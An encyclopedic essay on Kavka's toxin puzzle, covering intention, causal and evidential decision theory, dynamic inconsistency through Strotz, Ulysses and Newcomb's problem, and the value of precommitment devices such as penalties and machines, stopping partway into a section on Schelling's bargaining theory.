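# The toxin puzzle and the incentive to bind or rewrite oneself

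## The toxin offer and why a rational agent seems unable to win it

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment about intention and rational choice. Gregory Kavka, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, published it in 1983 as a four-page article in the journal *Analysis*. A billionaire offers someone a large sum if, at a set moment, they intend to drink something unpleasant the next day. Because the money depends only on the intention, not on the drinking, a person who thinks the offer through seems unable to collect.

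Philosophers of action have used the puzzle to work out what an intention is and what can bring one about. It also interests decision theorists, who study which choices are rational given an agent's beliefs and aims. (An "agent" is anyone or anything that chooses among acts.) An agent that cannot win as it stands has a motive to become a different sort of agent before the deadline, for instance by restricting its later options or adopting another rule for making choices. This raises the questions of whether that is a sensible thing to want, and whether it counts against a rule of choice if the rule leads an agent to wish it had a different one.

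### The offer and its timetable

In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire places a vial of toxin in front of an agent one evening. Drinking it causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay the agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight, the agent intends to drink the toxin the following afternoon. A brain scanner detects the intention directly, and the agent has no doubt that it works, so pretending to have the intention would not help. The money will be in the agent's bank account by 10 a.m., some hours before the time to drink. The billionaire stresses that the agent is then free to change its mind, not drink the toxin and keep the money.

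Kavka puts no price on the day of illness. Suppose the agent would pay $10,000 to avoid it, a figure that all the worked examples to come will share. Intending and then drinking nets $990,000, and the four combinations look like this:

| | Drinks in the afternoon | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| **Intends at midnight** | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Does not intend at midnight** | −$10,000 | $0 |

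Intending at midnight to drink the toxin is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and drinking it in the afternoon costs $10,000, with neither amount depending on whether the agent also does the other. The agent would gladly go through the illness for the million, so fear of it is not the obstacle.

The prize is awarded for an intention, so the puzzle depends on what an intention is. People speak of intention when describing deeds (she broke the vase intentionally) and purposes (he went out with the intention of buying milk). The scanner has to detect intention for the future, the state of having settled on doing something later. This is more than a wish, and it differs from a forecast, since a passenger can be sure of being seasick tomorrow without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports an influential account by the philosopher Michael Bratman, on which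 intentions are "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes". A pro-attitude is any state of being in favour of something. Intentions are distinctive, for Bratman, because people tend to keep them without reopening the question and plan around them. Someone who intends to fly to Paris on Friday looks up trains to the airport and turns down a dinner that evening. Many philosophers add that people who intend to do something also believe they will do it. Others dispute this, but some link between intention and belief will matter below.

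### Reasoning back from the afternoon

The agent's first thought is that this is easy money. Doubts begin when it starts from the end of the timetable and works backwards.

By the afternoon the money is either in the account or not, and the agent can check. If it is there, drinking leaves the agent with $990,000 and not drinking leaves it with $1,000,000. If it is not there, drinking leaves the agent $10,000 worse off and not drinking changes nothing. Not drinking is better by $10,000 in both cases, and the drink affects nothing else, so the agent can work out what it will do before it learns whether it has won. Pittard, in *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle*, traces the difficulty to the fact that the reward depends only on the intention to drink, not on drinking.

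Now go back to midnight. The agent has already followed this reasoning, and it expects to find it just as convincing tomorrow. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, lays out Kavka's argument in numbered steps, which come down to this:

1. Nothing the agent does in the afternoon can affect whether it has won, so it will have no good reason to drink.
2. It will have a substantial reason not to drink, namely the pain.
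3. It recognises both of these facts at midnight.
4. No one can intend to do what they rightly believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
5. Therefore the agent cannot form the intention, and cannot win the money.

The billionaire's terms settle most of the steps in this argument. Anyone who thinks the agent can win has to dispute step 4 or find a good reason to drink that does not depend on the consequences of drinking. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent dissenters. Both defend versions of the idea that a rational agent can drink by resolve alone, which needs its own section.

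Kavka argues that an agent cannot get around the problem by planning to intend tonight and change its mind after breakfast, because an agent with this plan does not intend to drink. At most, it intends to form that intention, and the scanner would correctly detect a plan not to drink. An agent might still sincerely intend to drink at midnight and then, to its own surprise, decide against it at noon. It would then receive $1,000,000 without drinking, the best outcome in the table, but it cannot plan to do so.

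Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, borrows a golf comparison from earlier work on a related problem. A golfer's follow-through cannot affect a ball that has already left the club. Yet a golfer who knows that an injury will prevent the follow-through cannot make the right swing beforehand, because the earlier movement has to be the start of the later one.

Van Hees and Roy make the same point formally in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (2007). They draw the offer as a decision tree, a diagram in which each fork is a choice. The agent first chooses whether to form the intention to drink and, if it does, then chooses whether to drink. The plan with the highest payoff is to form the intention and then not drink. But van Hees and Roy also require that an agent that intends to form an intention to do something must intend to do that thing. The only plan that includes forming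 the intention and meets this requirement is to form it and drink, which yields $990,000, less than the highest payoff. No plan is therefore both consistent and payoff-maximizing. They also prove that some payoffs will produce this conflict in any decision problem where forming an intention is itself a choice and intentions can have effects of their own.

The puzzle does not depend on a perfect scanner either. Wapner works out what the offer is worth when the test makes mistakes. In a slightly simplified version of his model, M is the prize, T is the cost of the illness and p is the probability that the test classifies the agent correctly. An agent that intends to drink, says so and goes through with it can expect pM − T. An agent that claims this intention without having it can expect (1 − p)M. If M is $1,000,000, T is $10,000 and the test is right nine times in ten, the first agent can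 expect $890,000 and the second $100,000. The first agent does better whenever p is above 0.505, so the test only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. By this calculation, the agent should intend to drink. Wapner concludes that a rational agent cannot form that intention, because it knows that it will have no reason to drink when the day comes.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

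So far, "better" has meant only more dollars after subtracting the cost of the illness. An agent that is unsure how its act bears on the outcome needs a rule for weighing the possibilities, and there are two main candidates.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose expected causal consequences are best. For each act A, the agent goes through the possible states of the world S. It multiplies the value of doing A in S by the probability that S would hold if it did A, and then adds up the results:

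U(A) = Σ P(S would hold if the agent did A) × value(A and S)

The probability here measures an act's influence on outcomes. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent following this rule looks for efficacious acts, meaning acts that would produce good outcomes, and gives no weight to whether an act is a sign of good outcomes.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything it already knows. The sum has the same form, but it uses the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), which is how likely S is given that the agent does A, whether or not A influences S.

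Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which EDT and CDT recommend different choices. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is excellent evidence that it contains the million. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is in the closed box and taking the transparent one adds $1,000.

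On the afternoon of the toxin offer, CDT and EDT agree that the agent should not drink. Let r be the agent's probability that it has won. Under CDT, drinking is worth $1,000,000r − $10,000 and not drinking is worth $1,000,000r, so drinking is worth $10,000 less whatever r is. EDT gives the same answer once the agent has checked its bank balance, because drinking gives no evidence about a fact the agent already knows. Before midnight, Kavka's character looks for an evidential reason to drink, hoping to learn that earlier recipients of the offer won if and only if they drank. A nephew who is a private investigator reports that there were no earlier recipients or, in a variant, that past winners drank less often than past losers.

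CDT evaluates the midnight intention as well as the final act, though it is sometimes read as evaluating only the act. The intention *causes* the payment, by way of the scanner and the bank. If q is the chance that an agent with the intention goes on to drink, then having the intention is worth $1,000,000 − $10,000q. That is at least $990,000, whereas an agent that lacks the intention and doesn't drink gets nothing. So an agent that follows CDT strongly wants the intention, but by the same rule it will refuse the toxin the next day.

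The agent may be unable simply to choose to intend to drink the toxin. Levy points out that an intention can be rational to have without anyone being able to form it, and that assuming otherwise would beg the question against Kavka. Within decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle of maximizing utility evaluates a choice only among options that the agent can adopt immediately and at will. If intending to drink is not one of those options, the agent cannot choose it, even if it values the intention at nearly a million dollars.

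### Why the intention will not form

Kavka explains the failure by arguing that intentions are better understood as dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. By such reasons he means features of the act or of its possible consequences that the agent values. Drinking the toxin has no such feature. The million is a consequence of intending to drink, so it gives the agent no reason to drink. If intentions were inner performances, or commands that people give themselves, the agent would need only to produce one at midnight. Kavka's character tries something like this in the last minutes, gritting their teeth and muttering that they will drink. In Kavka's view, reasons for acting constrain what people can intend, much as evidence constrains what they can believe. Someone offered a fortune to believe that the moon is hollow has a motive for the belief but no evidence for it.

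The other half of Kavka's diagnosis is that people judge an intention both by the consequences of having it and by whether the intended act is rational, and these two standards conflict in the toxin case. Normally, reasons to intend an act are also reasons to do it. Whatever makes it sensible to intend to see a dentist, for example, also makes it sensible to see one. But here the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, and the agent has no reason to actually drink it.

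Kavka concludes that "something has to give way": rational action, rational intention, or some part of the agent's own rationality. An agent that will act rationally tomorrow goes without the intention that would pay tonight. If it did manage the intention, it would have to be disposed to do something pointless and painful. Or it might lose its correct belief that drinking is unnecessary for winning. An agent that wrongly thought the payment depended on the drinking could intend to drink without any strain, would drink, and would end up $990,000 better off for its mistake. (Kavka had already made similar points about conditional intentions in a 1978 article on deterrence.)

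Most philosophers accept that an ordinary rational agent cannot win the prize simply by deciding to. They disagree about why, which matters in practice because the reason determines what would have to change in an agent before it could win.

A stricter explanation than Kavka's holds that deliberation can lead to an intention only through reasons for doing the thing intended. Rudy-Hiller thinks this is too strict, and points to cases in which people decide for the sake of having decided. Someone torn between two holidays may choose one tonight just to stop thinking about it and concentrate on urgent work. Kavka's view can allow for this, since the person has some reason to take either holiday.

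Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, challenges Kavka's view with the case of Ted, whom an evil genius forces to swallow any non-lethal liquid toxin in his vicinity, by trickery or in his sleep if necessary, unless Ted is going to drink it on purpose. Ted also never loses an intention except by deliberately giving it up. When the billionaire arrives, Ted reasons that he will be ill tomorrow anyway, so he might as well intend to drink and be rich. He knows he has no reason to drink. But he will have no reason to abandon the intention either, since abandoning it would not spare him the illness, so he can settle on drinking and expect to do it intentionally. Mele concludes that the rest of us cannot form the intention because we are convinced that we will not even try to drink, and nobody can intend to do something they are convinced they will not even attempt. This conviction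 normally comes with having no reason to drink, but the lack of a reason does not in itself prevent the intention.

Kavka's claim was about intentions in general, so a single possible exception is enough to damage it, even if it is doubtful how much a man who cannot avoid the toxin can teach us about people who can. Rudy-Hiller accepts the exception and draws a different lesson, that agents cannot intend an act if they believe they will have no *motive* that could explain their doing it on purpose. A motive in this sense need not justify anything. Weak-willed people, for example, have clear motives for intentions that they themselves consider unjustified. Ted's motive, on this account, is the intention itself, together with the absence of any reason to revoke it. That is a thin motive, as Rudy-Hiller partly concedes. It also brings the account closer to Kavka's, because the ordinary agent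 has a $10,000 reason to revoke the intention and Ted does not.

The question is still open. Semerani (2025) lists several competing explanations in the abstract of a conference talk on the puzzle, including that the agent has no reason to drink and that it does not believe it will. For an ordinary agent both are true, because it sees no reason to drink and so does not expect to. One could be true without the other only if someone tampered with the agent or its surroundings, which the billionaire's contract is meant to prevent.

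### What the contract excludes

The agent's son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests creating an outside reason to drink. The agent could promise someone that it will drink, choosing a person who would never release it from the promise. It could sign a binding agreement to give all its assets, including the million, to its least favourite political party if it fails to drink. It could even hire a killer to enforce the plan. Such arrangements would make drinking the better choice in the afternoon, so the agent could intend to drink as easily as it intends to go to work. A guaranteed penalty of more than $10,000 would be enough.

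The agent's daughter, a lawyer, has read the contract and reports that it excludes outside incentives of this kind. It also excludes hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, forgetting the main facts of the situation, and similar gimmicks. A promise to oneself is a borderline case. Kavka remarks that it could help a person who takes pride in never releasing themselves from such promises, but that his character is not such a person.

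Mele shows why the clause about forgetting is needed. Without it, the agent could arrange tonight for the toxin to be in tomorrow's tea, and for itself to forget the arrangement by then. At midnight it could intend to drink the toxin unknowingly in its tea, while aware that it would have no reason to drink toxin.

Kavka excludes these methods to ask what an agent can intend using only its own reasoning. Each is also a way to win. A penalty changes which act is rational in the afternoon, hypnosis produces the intention without going through the agent's reasons, and forgetting removes knowledge the agent would otherwise use in its reasoning. The later sections lift some of the exclusions to examine what an agent would do if it could use such methods. They start with the question of whether an agent that wants one thing at midnight and another in the afternoon is inconsistent.

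## Testing whether the agent is inconsistent over time

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it now wants its later self to do one thing but that later self will choose another. LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* describes an agent that thinks it should do a certain thing if events turn out a certain way, but does something else when they do. For example, someone might decide on Tuesday that if they buy whisky the next day, they should save it for the weekend even if they feel tempted. On Wednesday they buy the whisky and drink it immediately. A smoker who stops wanting cigarettes after learning that they cause cancer is not inconsistent in this sense, because the smoker has new information.

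The agent facing the toxin offer looks much like the whisky drinker. Before midnight it wants its later self to drink the toxin, but in the afternoon it refuses. New information doesn't explain the refusal, because the agent learns only its bank balance overnight and refuses whatever the balance is. But the agent has not given in to a craving, since it dislikes the illness exactly as much in the afternoon as it did the night before.

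Three tests help to separate these cases, and an agent fails a test if the answer is yes:

1. The ranking test: does the agent's ranking of final outcomes reverse between the earlier time and the later one?
2. The plan test: does the later self depart from the plan that the earlier self ranks best?
3. The payment test: would the earlier self pay to fix the later choice?

### Ulysses, the toxin and the two boxes

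In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past an island where the Sirens' singing seduces sailors into staying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents his situation as a decision tree. Ulysses can order his crew to tie him to the mast and reach home after some humiliation, or he can sail unrestrained and choose, when he hears the singing, between continuing home and staying on the island indefinitely. Before the voyage, he would most like to sail home unrestrained, and he prefers the humiliation to never getting home. But he predicts that the song will change what he wants.

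Newcomb's problem (Nozick 1969), with its predictor and two boxes, also involves an earlier and a later self. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) considers what the agent would want before the predictor decides whether to put the million in the closed box. If the agent could irrevocably resolve then to take only the closed box, the resolution would cause the predictor to fill it, so an agent that follows CDT wants to make that resolution. If it can't, it will take both boxes once they are in front of it.

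| | Ulysses | Toxin offer | Newcomb's problem, for a CDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the ranking of outcomes reverse?** | Yes: first home, then the island | No | No |
| **Does the later self depart from the best plan?** | Yes: he would stay with the Sirens | Yes: it does not drink | Yes: it takes both boxes |
| **Would the earlier self pay to fix the choice?** | Yes: he accepts humiliation | Yes: up to $990,000 | Yes: up to $999,000 if the predictor never errs |

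The toxin agent passes the ranking test because it always ranks the four possible outcomes in the same order: the million without the illness, the million with it, neither, and the illness alone. It fails the plan test under van Hees and Roy's consistency requirement, which rules out planning to intend to drink and then not drink. The best remaining plan is to intend to drink and then drink, and the agent abandons it in the afternoon. The agent also fails the payment test, because a guarantee that it would drink tomorrow would let it form the intention tonight and so win the million.

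An agent that follows EDT passes all three tests in Newcomb's problem, since it wants beforehand to take only the closed box and then does so. In the toxin puzzle it does no better than a CDT agent, since it also refuses to drink.

### Strotz on changing tastes

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people who choose the best plan for spending their resources over time will stick to it if they are free to reconsider. Strotz concluded that they generally will not, even when they correctly foresee their future desires and means.

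In Strotz's model, a person at time τ values a plan at

V(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t) dt

Here C(t) is what the person consumes at time t, u is the satisfaction it gives them then, and λ is a weight that depends on how far t is from the present. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. The date may matter to someone because it is their birthday, a reason that is equally strong all year. They may also give it more weight as it approaches, simply because it is closer.

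Suppose someone gives full weight to today's pleasures, a weight of 0.6 to tomorrow's and 0.5 to those of the day after. On Monday they compare a treat worth 10 on Tuesday with a treat worth 15 on Wednesday. With these weights, the treats are worth 6 and 7.5, so they plan to wait. On Tuesday the treats are worth 10 and 9, so they take the smaller one. They fail the ranking test because their preference reversed even though they learned nothing new.

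Strotz proved that only weightings of the form λ(t) = kᵗ, which shrink by the same proportion with each further day of delay, rule out such reversals. With weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.36, on Monday the person would prefer Tuesday's treat (6 against 5.4), and on Tuesday they still would (10 against 9). Experiments suggest that people and other animals often do not discount in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save comes up, prefers one more small indulgence.

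Strotz thought a rational person could have such preferences but would take the coming conflict into account. One way to do so is precommitment, taking a step now that makes the later choice certain or much more likely. Strotz took an academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, giving up the interest, and thought people joined savings clubs with poor returns for the same reason. The other way is what Strotz called consistent planning, rejecting any plan one will not follow and picking the best of the rest. People who do neither, because they don't foresee the conflict, become "spendthrifts", who keep making plans and breaking them.

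The toxin agent can satisfy Strotz's condition and still abandon its plan. Suppose it weights all days equally, so that at midnight and in the afternoon alike it considers a day of illness as bad as losing $10,000. It still refuses to drink. Strotz's result does not cover this case because the billionaire pays for the plan itself, while in Strotz's model making a plan has no effects of its own and satisfaction depends only on what people consume.

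### Naive and sophisticated choosers

Later writers call the two attitudes to a foreseeable change of mind naive and sophisticated choice. A naive chooser assumes it can follow any path through the decision tree and starts on the one that now looks best. A naive Ulysses expects to sail past the Sirens' island, so he doesn't order his crew to tie him up, and he never gets home. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from what it will want at each later point. A sophisticated Ulysses sees that he will stay with the Sirens if he sails unrestrained, compares that with being tied to the mast, and has his crew tie him up.

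This decision is hard to fault given what Ulysses knows about himself. But some philosophers hold that he is rational only when he chooses, not over the whole voyage, because sailing past unrestrained would have been even better. Yudkowsky reports a similar complaint from Edward McClennen, that sophisticated choosers settle for second-best outcomes and keep spending resources on precommitments that a steadier agent would not need.

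Sophistication helps the toxin agent less than it helps Ulysses, who can have himself tied to the mast. The agent predicts that it will refuse to drink, and the contract forbids it to bind itself, so it can't form the intention and gets nothing. An agent naive enough not to foresee its change of mind could collect the million and then refuse the toxin. But an ordinary naive chooser would plan from the start to refuse, so it wouldn't have the intention either.

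So Ulysses can use foresight to protect himself from his later self, whereas the toxin agent misses out on a fortune because of it. This is some reason to doubt that the two have the same problem.

### Is passing the ranking test enough?

The toxin agent's unchanging tastes don't prove that it is consistent over time, since an agent can rank all final outcomes the same way throughout and still waste money on reversing its own decisions. Yudkowsky shows this with the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices first described in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of gambles is the same as a 34% chance of playing the first pair.

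Suppose someone with these preferences will play a game at noon. The game continues only if a hundred-sided die shows 34 or less. A switch then determines whether the player gets the certain $2,400 or the gamble on $2,500. Before noon, the player pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If the game continues after the roll, the player pays another penny to set it back. The player has then spent two cents to leave the switch where it started, despite always preferring more money to less.

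The toxin agent isn't open to quite this kind of exploitation. Suppose the contract allowed binding devices, and a seller offered one tonight for $1,000 that would force the agent to drink. Tomorrow afternoon the seller unexpectedly offers to switch the device off for $5,000. The agent accepts both offers and does not drink. The second payment cancels the commitment that the first one bought, but the agent receives the million in between. It finishes with $994,000, whereas it would have had nothing without the device.

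### Time-invariance

Yudkowsky proposes to distinguish wasteful payments from useful ones by asking whether it matters when the agent makes its decision. A problem is "time-invariant" if the outcome of performing a given act at a given time doesn't depend on when the agent decided to perform it. In a time-invariant problem, an agent that pays to decide early could have made the same decision at the last moment and kept the fee. Yudkowsky takes such a payment to be a sign of dynamic inconsistency. If a problem is not time-invariant, deciding early may lead to a better outcome, and there is nothing wrong with paying to do so.

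By this standard, Newcomb's problem counts against CDT. The predictor is almost never wrong, whether agents decide a month ahead or at the last moment, so those who decide on the spot to take only the closed box almost always find the million in it. A CDT agent that pays $500 to bind itself to taking one box gets the same million that one-boxers get without paying.

The causal theorist replies that the agent only appears to reverse its preferences, because deciding early and deciding late have different effects. An early resolution to take one box causes the predictor to fill it, while a late decision has no influence on what is inside. At every moment the agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing. It wants to bind itself in order to influence the predictor, not because it fears its preferences will change.

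A two-player game of McClennen's, which Yudkowsky discusses, shows why this reply is reasonable in at least some cases. The first player either trusts the second or plays safe, and the second player then either cooperates or exploits. (The labels for the moves are simplified.) The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player exploits |
|---|---|---|
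| **First player trusts** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First player plays safe** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The second player does better by exploiting, no matter what the first player does. The first player foresees this and plays safe, so each gets 2. If the second player could give up 0.2 to commit visibly to cooperating, the first player would trust them and the second player would get 2.8. The second player wants to commit in order to change what the first player does, not because of weakness of will. Exploiting a trusting partner is the second player's favourite outcome both before and during the game.

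If someone asked the toxin agent at midnight what it should do tomorrow on finding the million in its account, it would say that it should not drink, and it will act on that answer. If someone asked Ulysses before he heard the song what he should do on hearing it, he would say that he should sail on, but he won't. So on the conditional definition of dynamic inconsistency, Ulysses is inconsistent and the toxin agent is not. The toxin agent wants its later self to drink only because it can't otherwise intend to drink.

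Yudkowsky answers the causal theorist with a case in which followers of EDT could make the same sort of excuse. In "Newcomb's Soda", experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. Subjects who got the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets an extra $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

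When the ice cream arrives, an EDT agent expects $900,000 if it eats chocolate and $101,000 if it eats vanilla, so it eats chocolate. Before drinking the soda, it would rather commit itself to vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda it will get. It then expects $501,000 from vanilla and $500,000 from chocolate, so it would pay up to $1,000 for the commitment. But a subject who eats vanilla receives the same payment whenever they decided on it. The EDT agent could object that the decision carries different *news* at different times. Yudkowsky argues that if this objection doesn't excuse the EDT agent, then the CDT agent shouldn't be excused on the grounds that its decision has different causal effects at different times.

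The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a causal theorist already thinks that agents should ignore news about things they cannot influence. They can therefore dismiss the EDT agent's excuse without giving up the CDT agent's. The soda case will mainly persuade people who already judge decisions by the outcomes correlated with them. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument comes close to the original disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers, and does not claim to have settled it at that point.

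### What an agent controls

The causal theorist cannot always appeal to the effects of deciding early. Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, discusses a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which the prediction is already fixed when the agent makes the first of two choices. The transparent box is empty, and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. The combined payoffs are:

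| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **One box, bet that the prediction was right** | $125 | −$75 |
| **One box, bet that it was wrong** | $75 | $75 |
| **Two boxes, bet that the prediction was right** | $25 | $25 |
| **Two boxes, bet that it was wrong** | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that trusts the predictor will bet that the prediction was right. But whichever box choice it makes along with that bet, another row of the table pays $50 more in both columns. So CDT recommends a series of acts that it would reject as a single plan, even though the agent's tastes do not change between the two choices and the agent learns nothing relevant.

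Schwarz accepts that some versions of CDT have this feature but denies that it is clearly a flaw. On his view, an agent controls only its present act at each point and should treat its future acts like those of another agent. Strotz had similarly described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. An agent therefore learns little about what to do from a ranking of whole plans, unless it can choose a whole plan.

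If this is right, failing the plan test doesn't count much against the toxin agent. It would choose the plan "intend and then drink" if it could settle the matter tonight, but it can't. This defence is odd when applied to intentions, though, because people form intentions precisely to settle tonight what they will do tomorrow, and they usually succeed. Someone who thought of tomorrow's self as a stranger would have little use for planning. Defenders of resolute choice, which means carrying out the earlier plan because it was the best plan, think the toxin agent gives up this ordinary ability too easily.

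### Which side the toxin offer favours

The dispute about time-invariance is easier to settle for the toxin offer than for Newcomb's problem. Suppose two agents both drink the toxin at two in the afternoon. One decided at eleven the night before to drink it, so it had the intention at midnight and received the money, ending up with $990,000 after the illness is counted. The other had no plan at midnight and didn't decide to drink until after lunch. It receives no money and is ill for a day, a loss equivalent to $10,000.

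The same act at the same hour leads to outcomes $1,000,000 apart, depending on when the agent made its decision. The toxin offer is therefore not time-invariant by Yudkowsky's own standard, which depends only on outcomes, not causes. The timing matters because Kavka's contract pays only for the agent's state at midnight. An agent that would pay to settle the matter before midnight is paying for something that a later decision cannot provide.

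This verdict would reverse if the billionaire used the scanner to predict whether the agent will drink, and paid on that prediction instead of on the intention. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, describes a similar version of Newcomb's problem, in which an evil genius scans an agent's brain and years later asks it for £1,000. If she predicted from the scan that it would pay, she has already written it a cheque for £1,000,000. If the billionaire's scanner were perfect, an agent that waited until after lunch to decide to drink would find the million already in its account, and would end up with the same $990,000 as one that had decided the night before. The problem would then be time-invariant by Yudkowsky's standard, and paying to decide early would look as wasteful as it does in Newcomb's problem.

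Under the actual contract, then, the toxin agent's willingness to pay for an early decision does not show that it is inconsistent over time in any sense that counts against it. But the agent would still prefer a decision rule that told it to drink in the afternoon, because it could then foresee at midnight that it would drink, and would have no trouble forming the intention. Preferring another rule to its own makes the agent *reflectively* inconsistent, which an agent can be without being dynamically inconsistent.

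## Binding the later self with penalties, contracts and machines

An agent that wishes it had a different decision rule can keep the one it has and change the consequences of refusing to drink, so that the same rule recommends drinking the next afternoon. Kavka's contract forbids outside incentives, but suppose the billionaire removes that clause. The agent then has until midnight to make sure it will drink, and to know that it will.

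### How a penalty works

Let F be the amount the agent will lose if it doesn't drink, and let e be the chance that someone will actually make it pay. Refusing the toxin then has an expected cost of e × F, while drinking costs $10,000. Any money already in the account is there either way, so it drops out of the comparison. The agent drinks if

e × F > $10,000

A penalty of $100,000 works only if enforcement is more than 10% likely. A penalty of $20,000 requires a likelihood above 50%, and a penalty of $10,000 or less will not work even if enforcement is certain. If the penalty is large and likely enough, the agent has an ordinary reason to drink, which is to avoid the penalty. By Kavka's own account of intention, it can therefore intend at midnight to drink.

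An agent never incurs a penalty that works, so a larger penalty need not leave it worse off. The economist Schelling (1956) makes the same point about threats in *An Essay on Bargaining*, but adds that people may not believe a grossly disproportionate threat. In the formula, such a threat would have a large F and a small e.

The enforcer must also be able to tell whether the agent drank. If the agent has a chance f of paying the penalty despite drinking, the condition becomes (e − f) × F > $10,000. If the enforcer can only guess, e and f are equal and the penalty gives no incentive to drink. Schelling notes a similar difficulty for anyone who buys a vote in a secret ballot, since the buyer can't check how the seller voted.

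The devices in Kavka's story differ in both quantities. For a promise, F is the guilt and lost trust the agent would suffer by breaking it, which for some people amounts to less than $10,000. The promise also has to be made to someone who will insist on it. A kind friend who sees in the morning that the money is safe won't want to make the agent ill, and will release the agent from the promise.

The contract to give everything to a disliked political party sets the penalty F at the agent's entire wealth, so F depends on whether the agent has won the million. An agent with $8,000 in savings would lose $1,008,000 by refusing to drink if it had won, but only $8,000 if it had not, which is too little to make it drink. With a perfect scanner the contract is still enough, because the agent knows that if it forms the intention, it will have the million to lose.

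Hiring a killer makes the penalty F so large that the probability of enforcement, e, can be tiny. If the agent values its life at $10 million, it will drink as long as the killer is more than 0.1% likely to shoot it for not drinking. But a 0.1% chance that the killer shoots it even though it drank is also an expected loss of $10,000, so the commitment can lose the agent more than it gains.

### A machine that administers the toxin

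Penalties and contracts leave the agent able to refuse the toxin but give it a reason to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts incentives of this kind, which win the later self's voluntary cooperation, with the more extreme strategy of taking away its power to thwart the plan. The ropes that held Ulysses to the mast are an example of the second strategy, as would be a machine that seized the agent in the afternoon and forced it to swallow the toxin.

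Such a machine guarantees that the agent will swallow the toxin, but it probably wouldn't win the agent the money. At midnight the agent can predict that it will swallow the toxin tomorrow, much as a passenger can predict being seasick without intending to be. If intentions are dispositions to act for reasons, as Kavka thinks, the machine provides neither an act of the agent's nor a reason for one. The agent does intend to switch the machine on tonight, but the billionaire isn't paying for that intention. Wapner's version of the offer requires the agent to intend to drink *voluntarily*, which rules out the machine more clearly.

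Wapner also discusses a case that seems to support the opposite conclusion: the "doomsday machine", made famous by the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which would retaliate automatically against a nuclear attack. Wapner writes that because retaliation is guaranteed, the intention to retaliate is validated. But deterrence only requires the enemy to expect retaliation, so it works just as well if nobody intends to retaliate when the missiles arrive. The billionaire is paying for the intention itself, so a machine that guaranteed the act without anyone needing to intend it wouldn't earn the prize.

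A machine could still help indirectly by dosing the agent at three o'clock, but only if the agent has not drunk the toxin by then. The agent would be in much the same position as Mele's Ted, who will swallow toxin anyway and so has no reason to give up an intention to drink it on purpose. If the machine's dose were strong enough to cause two days of illness, drinking at two o'clock would save the agent $10,000. The machine would then act as a $20,000 penalty that is certain to be enforced, and the agent could intend to drink in the ordinary way.

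### What a device is worth

With a perfect scanner, an agent that cannot bind itself gets nothing, while one with a reliable penalty for not drinking gets $1,000,000 and a day of illness. If the illness is as bad as losing $10,000, the agent gains from any binding device that costs less than $990,000.

If the scanner is right only with probability p, Wapner's model gives the price. Without a device, the agent can only pretend to have the intention, which is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000. With one, it has the intention and drinks, which is worth p × $1,000,000 − $10,000. The gain from a free device is the difference:

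(2p − 1) × $1,000,000 − $10,000

This is positive when p is more than 0.505. The threshold is the same as for the intention itself because a device is a means of getting the intention.

| Scanner's accuracy | Expected without a device | Expected with a free device | Gain from binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $490,000 | −$10,000 |
| 50.5% | $495,000 | $495,000 | $0 |
| 75% | $250,000 | $740,000 | $490,000 |
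| 90% | $100,000 | $890,000 | $790,000 |
| 100% | $0 | $990,000 | $990,000 |

Paying for the device raises the threshold. If the device costs $100,000, the scanner has to be right more than 55.5% of the time.

Wapner reports estimates that existing lie detectors are 70% to 80% accurate. At those levels a device would be worth between $390,000 and $590,000, so binding would pay even with existing equipment. At 75% accuracy, though, one bound agent in four would drink the toxin, become ill and receive no money.

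### Why having fewer options can help

Making one of your own options worse can help in a negotiation, even though an unwanted option is normally harmless because you can ignore it. As Schelling's work on bargaining explains, each side's behaviour depends on what it expects the other to do, so "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".
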